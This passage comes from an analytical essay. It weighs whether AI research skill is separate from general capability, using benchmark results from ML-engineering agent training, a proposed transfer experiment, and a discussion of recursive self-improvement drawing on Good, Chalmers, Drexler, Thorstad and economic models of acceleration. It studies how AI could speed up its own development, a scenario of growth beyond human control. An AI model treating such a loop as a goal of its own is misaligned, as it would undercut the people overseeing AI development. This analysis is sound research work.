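| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned only | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) | 6.8% to 13.1% |
| ML-Agent (7 billion weights) | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% to 21.0% |

ML-Agent improved by 15.9% on the ten new tasks, nearly as much as on the three familiar ones (18.0%). But almost four fifths of the improvement on new tasks came from two, one about whales and one about removing noise. On the other eight, ML-Agent improved by an average of 4.2%, about half of GPT-5's improvement in its two better scaffolds. The claim that ML-Agent matches GPT-5 is therefore too strong, though it clearly learned something that applies beyond the nine tasks it was trained on.

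Training on a wider variety of tasks seems to have helped. Reinforcement learning on three tasks improved performance on new tasks by about 3%, compared with about 6% for six tasks and about 16% for nine. The results also depended on the starting model. When Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the plain base model, it got worse overall, which they blame on its poor ability to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version gained about 13% on familiar tasks but lost about 12% on new ones. The version that had first imitated the other agent gained on both. A model apparently needs one skill before it can learn another, which is the kind of dependence that mutualism describes.

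In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, a third group, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), generated artificial tasks so that a model could not simply remember well-known competitions. Each task had 50 to 200 examples and a hidden rule linking the data to the answers. The small datasets cut the time to run a program from about 200 seconds to under 15. Three models of 8 to 30 billion weights practised on these tasks and then won 20% to 67% more medals on real Kaggle competitions than versions that had only imitated good solutions. The gains carried over to scaffolds the models had not practised in and to a second collection of machine-learning tasks.

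### How far the practice carries over

All of those tests cover only ML engineering, so they can't show whether the models also got better at anything else. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) states that researchers mostly test agents this way, on tasks like the ones used in training.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model in three stages and tested it after each stage on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions.

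| Training so far | Medal rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% ± 5.5 |
| + general coding and tool use | 47.0% ± 1.5 |
| + demonstrations of ML engineering and science | 62.1% ± 1.5 |
| + reinforcement learning on ML engineering | 72.7% ± 2.6 |

The finished model, MLExpert, won medals as often as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 did in the same scaffold. In Claude Code, a scaffold it had not trained with, it won medals in 69.7% of competitions, compared with 42.4% for the original model. These rates count bronze and gold the same, but MLExpert won gold in 50% of competitions and Kimi K3 in 64%, although Du and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

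The researchers also tested MLExpert on three kinds of work outside Kaggle. The first was NatureBench Lite, a set of ten tasks in which an agent tries to match or beat results from scientific papers. MLExpert clearly beat the published result on five tasks, while the original model did so on none. These tasks are fairly similar to MLExpert's training, which included tasks built in the same way from other papers.

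The second was to write a better scaffold for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to help it solve more problems from a mathematics competition. With the scaffold that the original model wrote, GPT-4.1 nano solved 23.3% of problems from years not used in the search. With MLExpert's, it solved 43.7%, more than with Kimi K3's (40.0%) but less than with GLM-5.3's (48.1%). MLExpert had learned to improve machine-learning programs, and some of that skill evidently helps improve the software around a language model.

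The third was a set of 12 tasks from MLS-Bench, which rewards new methods. MLExpert raised the average score from 0.32 to 0.43. Four tasks account for 87% of the gain, and the average on the other eight rose by 0.02. If inventing methods were just a form of ML engineering, the improvement would probably be more even.

Du and colleagues did not report how MLExpert does on science exams, writing, customer service or ordinary software repair, where the deep and contingent cases predict very different results. If one ability lay behind all these skills, a model that had caught up with Kimi K3 in ML engineering should have nearly caught up with it everywhere else. A few hundred demonstrations and some practice on Kaggle competitions are unlikely to have improved MLExpert that broadly, but testing it on a few inexpensive exams would settle the question for this model.

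One defence of the deep case is that the original Qwen model might already have had most of the ability it needed, and practice might have taught it how to use that ability in a long project. This defence rests on an argument by Yue and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find. The defence fits the speed of the improvement, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how the demonstrations helped, because they came from the larger models GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max and could have taught the small model methods it did not know.

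### From software work to research

The most direct evidence on whether practice at other tasks makes a model better at research comes from the first stage of MLExpert's training. Training on general coding and tool use raised the medal rate by 9.1 points, about a quarter of the whole improvement. But the original model's score was so uncertain that a gain of this size could be due to chance. The stages also used different amounts and kinds of data, so their shares of the improvement don't measure how much of ML engineering is general skill. Du and colleagues did not train a version that skipped the first stage, which would have shown whether coding practice made the later stages work better.

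Mehta and colleagues have stronger evidence that practice carries over to other tasks, though less of it concerns research. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 software tasks from Surge AI, the company they work for. The model improved on all six benchmarks they tested it on.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
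| DeepSWE (new software features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line tasks) | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of 3) | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (projects of many hours) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Two of these include some machine learning. Machine learning is one of seven fields in Terminal-Bench 3, and SWE-Marathon has some ML engineering among its 20 projects. Mehta and colleagues don't report the machine-learning results separately for either, so the gains could have come entirely from other fields. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from one finished project to five, which could be due to chance. One project needed a powerful graphics processor, which they didn't have, so it counted as a failure both times.

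The change in the model's behaviour is more relevant to research than its scores are. Before the training, it often completed most of a task but missed a requirement or checked its work badly. In one task, it had to write a program that solves a physical equation in two dimensions. It treated the problem as one-dimensional and then tested its program on data it had made under the same assumption, so the test could not expose the mistake. After the training, it first chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input should produce it, and used the pair as an independent check. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge.

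Researchers need this habit too. Claude Opus 4.8 did not check its assumptions when it tried a few detectors without success and concluded that no detector could work. If practice at software can teach a model to check its own assumptions, then part of research judgement may come from a more general skill at careful work. But Mehta and colleagues chose these examples from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they illustrate what the improvement can look like but don't show how common it is.

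The same group reports that practice at office work, with no software tasks, raised another model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Persistence on long tasks may be one thing that office work, programming and research have in common.

Practice on short problems seems to carry over less. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, two small models scored the same or slightly higher on logic puzzles and short programs. The training method also matters. Mehta and colleagues cite a study by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other fields better than training models to imitate solutions to the same problems. A failure to carry over might therefore result more from the training method than from how the skills are related.

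Neither explanation fits these results well on its own. If skills moved together only because developers train for both, training on office work should not improve software skills, and Kaggle practice should not improve scaffold design. If one ability were the only cause, a 35-billion-weight model should not be able to match much larger models in one field after a little specialised training, unless it also matched them in other fields. Both results would make sense if skills shared some components or if improving one skill helped improve others. Nearly all of the evidence on research skill is about engineering, and nobody has shown how training a model to compare research ideas affects its other skills.

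### Training each skill alone

The experiment that would decide the matter starts with several identical copies of one model. One copy practises only research tasks, another only software tasks with no machine learning in them, and a third gets no further training. All three then take the same tests of research, software and unrelated skills such as science questions and customer service. The amount that carries over can be expressed as a ratio:

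transfer from A to B = gain in B after training on A / gain in B after equal training on B

Both gains are on the same test, so it doesn't matter that a point on one benchmark is worth more than a point on another. The explanations predict different ratios. The third and fourth rows of the table use the numbers from the earlier examples: 40 coding elements and 60 research elements with 30 in common, and an *m* of 0.5. For overlapping elements, the training is spread evenly over all the elements the practised skill uses.

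| Explanation | From coding to research | From research to coding |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1 | 1 |
| Separate skills | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping elements | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mutual help | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ratios in the last two rows are too close to tell the two explanations apart on their own, since different overlaps or a different *m* would change them. To help separate them, a fourth copy could practise software first and then research. If it gained more from the research practice than the copy that went straight to research, that would favour mutual help.

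A fifth copy should be trained only to use the tools and submit a valid answer. Without this comparison, a model that had only stopped making formatting mistakes would seem to have become better at research. The research tests should also include designing experiments and interpreting results, because a high ratio for ML engineering might not hold for these tests of judgement.

Testing this would take much less computing than estimating a loading, which needs scores from about a hundred models. One pass through MLE-Bench Lite takes up to 264 processor-hours at the 12 hours per task that Du and colleagues allow. Three passes for each of five copies would take up to about 4,000 processor-hours, plus the training and the other tests. Repeating the experiment with stronger models would take more computing, but it would be useful because practice might carry over differently in a model that can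 already finish long projects.

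## What does the answer mean for a capability that can be applied to itself?

An AI system that is good at AI research could help build a better AI researcher, which could help build a better one still. The best-known arguments for such a loop start from general intelligence, but a research skill separable from general capability could also drive one, provided that AI systems could use the skill to improve the skill itself. Whether the growth would last depends more on how much each improvement helps with the next than on where research skill comes from.

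### From Good's machine to a self-amplifying capacity

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

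In Good's argument, an ultraintelligent machine is skilled at designing machines by definition. A machine that surpassed people at law, medicine and mathematics but not at designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. For real systems, the link between intelligence and design skill depends on how they develop. Good assumed that whatever makes a machine better at intellectual work in general also makes it better at designing machines, and comparisons of general and research scores can help to test that assumption.

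In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined a stronger version of this claim, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regarded it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and listed several ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Intelligence may also correlate poorly with design ability, in which case more intelligent systems "need not be better designers".

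Chalmers then restated the argument without assuming that there is a single thing called intelligence. He used two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G comes with at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, such as skill at science, and a large enough increase in G can always raise it. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G and H will both explode unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

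One of his candidates for G is programming ability. Suppose people have 100 units of it and can create a system with 110. That system is 10% better than its makers, so the best system it can create is at least 10% better than the best they could create, which gives 121 units. The next generation has 133, and the 49th has over 100 times as much as people do. If G′ is the highest level of G that a system can create, the requirement for any system *x* with more G than another system *y* is:

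G′(*x*) / G′(*y*) ≥ G(*x*) / G(*y*)

H can grow much more slowly than G, but it can't have a ceiling. If H rose by only one point each time G doubled, it would still eventually reach any level. If it rose with every increase in G but never passed 100 points, it would fail the requirement despite having a perfect rank correlation with G. This is one reason a strong correlation between benchmarks doesn't establish the link between G and H needed for the argument.

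### Which premise the evidence on research skill bears on

A strong link between general capability and research skill would support a different premise of the argument depending on which capacity is G. In the original version, intelligence was both G and H. If general capability is G, the link supports the premise that G amplifies itself, because generally stronger models would be better at making models. If research skill is G and general capability is H, the link supports the premise that G and H are correlated. Research skill could then amplify itself even without the link, but the link would help determine whether other abilities grew too.

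Research skill seems the better candidate for G, since it is close to the ability to make better AI. But an AI system can improve without becoming a better AI researcher. The agents in PostTrainBench taught small models to call functions and answer science questions, and nobody tested whether those models had become better at research. The small models also remained far weaker than the agents that trained them, whereas the argument requires a system that can create something better than itself. The agents had little chance of doing that with ten hours and one processor, though, so the results can't show what they could do with a laboratory's resources.

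Benchmark scores cannot show that an increase is proportionate, because their scales have no real zero or equal steps. Chalmers similarly acknowledges that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is.

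A weak correlation between research skill and other abilities would be less damaging than it looks. Chalmers points out that G need not correlate with H itself, only with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, an AI system could be an excellent machine-learning researcher and a poor chemist but still be able to train another system that was good at chemistry. The correlations need to hold within only one type of system, so developers would need to find only one design in which research skill kept improving.

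### If research skill is separable

On the sceptical reading, if research skill is separable from general intelligence, then general intelligence does not amplify itself. Developers could spend years making assistants better at law, medicine and conversation without making them better at AI research. They would have to improve research skill separately, and Good's argument does not imply that this skill would improve itself.

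The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. The criticism has some force against the version of the argument that relies on proportionality, although Chalmers himself named a poor correlation between intelligence and the ability to design as a possible weakness. It has less force against the version with G and H, where G can itself be the ability to design.

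*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could repeatedly speed up its own development without a generally intelligent agent. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI systems can automate those tasks one after another. Each advance in AI makes it easier to automate more of the work that produces the next advance. The improvement takes place across many tools and services, not inside one machine that rewrites itself. One tool might write training code, another might clean data, and a third might look for errors in the results, without any of them being good at much else.

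In Drexler's account, general ability belongs to the system as a whole, which includes a service for developing new services. If someone needs a translator for a language the system doesn't cover, the system develops one. Drexler argues that agents would be one kind of product of this process rather than what drives it. He also expects people to be able to guide and monitor the process without taking part in every step.

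Drexler's account fits Chalmers's version of the argument if G belongs to the collection of tools. It also fits some of the evidence on research skill. After practice on machine-learning tasks, MLExpert, a 35-billion-weight model, matched much larger models at Kaggle competitions, and in TasteVal one agent designed the experiments while another did the programming. But leading laboratories have so far relied mainly on general models, such as Claude at Anthropic, for many kinds of research work. Specialised tools could drive a loop, but they may not be the first to do so.

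### A loop with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how little depends on whether research skill is general. Let *g* be general capability and *s* a specific skill at research that owes nothing to it. Research skill *r* combines the two:

*r* = λ*g* + *s*

Here λ is how much research skill rises when general capability rises by one unit. In each round, AI systems use their research skill to improve the next generation, adding *a* × *r* to general capability and *b* × *r* to the specific skill. After one round:

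new *r* = λ(*g* + *ar*) + (*s* + *br*) = *r* × (1 + λ*a* + *b*)

With λ = 0.8, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, research skill grows by 8% a round, entirely through general capability. With λ = 0 and *b* = 0.08, it also grows by 8% a round, but general capability contributes nothing. The table shows the results after ten rounds when *r* and *g* both start at 100.

| | λ | *a* | *b* | Research skill | General capability |
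|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skill grows through general capability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 216 | 245 |
| Separate skill improves only itself | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 216 | 100 |
| Separate skill improves itself and general capability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 216 | 245 |
| Separate skill improves only general capability | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Research skill depends on general capability but improves nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

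Research skill doesn't have to depend on general capability to create a feedback loop, because a separate skill that improves itself grows just as fast. Even heavy dependence doesn't guarantee a loop, because neither research skill nor general capability grows if the research doesn't improve the next generation of models.

On the sceptical reading, research skill is separate and improves only general capability. General capability still doubles in ten rounds, but it rises by the same ten points each time because the researchers never get better. If the separate skill also improves itself, the result is the same as when research skill is mostly general, so someone who saw only the final figures could not tell which of the two cases produced them.

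Growth of 8% a round would become an explosion if better researchers also finished each round sooner. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round is shorter in proportion to the gain in research skill, so that the second takes 1/1.08 of a year. Infinitely many rounds would then take 13.5 years in total. In a more dramatic example from Chalmers, machines double in speed and become 10% more intelligent every two years of their own working time. That series would end in four years, although he notes that the laws of physics would stop it before anything became infinite.

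### Why a loading can't stand in for λ

λ is a causal quantity. It is how much research skill would rise if a developer raised general capability by one unit and did nothing else. A loading estimated across models measures how closely the two go together, whatever the reason. If the skills move together only because developers train for both (Burnham's contingent explanation), research skill could have a loading of 0.89 while λ is zero. A forecast that used the loading for λ would then predict a loop through general capability that doesn't exist.

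A noisy research benchmark, or a sample of models with similar general scores, can also make the loading small even when λ is large.

Even if the skills correlate only because of general capability, the loading and λ can differ, because a loading is in standard deviations and λ is in the units of the two scales. Suppose the loading is 0.9, and the standard deviation is 10 points for general capability and 5 for research skill. One more point of general capability then goes with 0.45 more points of research skill (0.9 × 5 / 10), so λ is 0.45. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, research skill would grow by 4.5% a round, half the 9% predicted by using the loading as λ.

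Training experiments, such as the one in which Du and colleagues had a model practice general coding before machine learning, come closer to measuring λ. They still provide little information about *a* and *b*, because people chose the training data and set up the training. To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers would have to let AI systems with different levels of research skill improve the next model, then measure how its general capability and research skill changed.

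### Will each round keep paying off?

The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however far the research has advanced. If they halve every round, the first example grows by 8%, then 4%, then 2%, and research skill levels off at about 17% above where it started. Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% levels off at about 21%. If *a* declines more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its first value in successive rounds, research skill never stops growing, but after 100 rounds it is only about 51% higher.

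Thorstad disputes this part of the argument. He grants, for the sake of discussion, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he questions how fast intelligence would then grow and for how long. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years it takes about 20. Many advocates have faster growth in mind. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but after a year and a half it has passed a thousand times its starting level and is approaching infinity.

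Thorstad argues that such claims are extraordinary, so they need extraordinary evidence, and a period of rapid growth is not enough. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth later slowed, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as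 in 1971.

This objection implies that *a* and *b* in the calculation fall. It applies whether research skill is part of general capability or separate from it, so evidence of a high loading doesn't weaken it.

Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. He compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. A 10% increase in intelligence might therefore lead to breakthroughs that amount to much more than a 10% improvement. But the comparison is hard to use, because nobody can say whether Turing was 10% better at design than the average person or a thousand times better. It also concerns one field at its beginning, when there were still easy ideas to find.

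A stronger reply comes from the history of computer chips, where research became much less productive but progress continued because companies put in much more effort. In most fields, the supply of people and money limits how fast effort can grow. AI research can produce systems that add to the research effort, so the question is whether that effort grows fast enough to make up for the problems getting harder.

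### Is the current feedback strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine this question with a series of mathematical models. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean such different things by it. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people.

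Cunningham and colleagues ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress with no increase in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Constant growth of 8% a year would not count, because the growth rate itself has to rise. An AI system might be able to replace human researchers without meeting this condition, so they reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

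Their basic feedback loop depends on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Higher efficiency makes later discoveries easier or harder, and it also produces more capable AI researchers. In the authors' model, progress accelerates if these two effects combined mean that a 1% rise in efficiency increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

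Suppose that without AI's help in research, a 10% rise in efficiency would speed up further improvement by only 5%. Returns would be diminishing, and progress would slow down. If better AI researchers add another 6%, the total is 11% and progress accelerates. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out acceleration, but the reply to Thorstad works only if AI's contribution is large enough to offset them.

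Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large it has to be by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A unit of algorithmic progress here is a roughly 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, which they estimate corresponds to 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each ECI point increased research effort by at least 15% (1 / 6.5).

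There is almost no direct evidence on the middle quantity, the counterpart of λ. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview said that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since such self-reports tend to be too high and engineers' work is only one input to research.

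However, this result is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If everything else stays the same, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year raises it to about 18%. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's rapidly rising use of coding agents suggests, the threshold is higher still.

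The estimate is thus compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, but it is poor evidence against a self-sustaining loop in the near future. In the note for METR, the two economists call the calculation "very loose". They name the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow loops and growth spurts

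The same economists also model a case in which the abilities that improve algorithms are separate from those that matter to the wider economy. Of these two sets of abilities, only the first affects whether algorithmic progress accelerates, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving much less at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because it is best suited to tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. It could still spread to other work, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

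A narrow loop is also more likely to stall. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part needed no computing power at all, efficiency would only double. Gains are also limited for any component that is already close to its maximum performance. A program that uses 50% of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however good the agents improving it are.

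*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows. The agents described so far are better at engineering than at inventing methods or choosing what to study, so they may quickly use up the improvements that need only engineering. Progress would then speed up again only with better judgement or with ideas from people.

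Limited computing power can slow the loop in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other research. If better researchers need more experiments to test their ideas, a shortage of processors will reduce the benefit of each gain in skill.

General capability could help with that shortage even if it did not directly improve research skill. Customers pay for models that can do many kinds of work, and developers can spend the money on processors, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in a fuller version of their model, where it can sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. They expect it to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms because it depends on earning or raising money and then building computing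 capacity.
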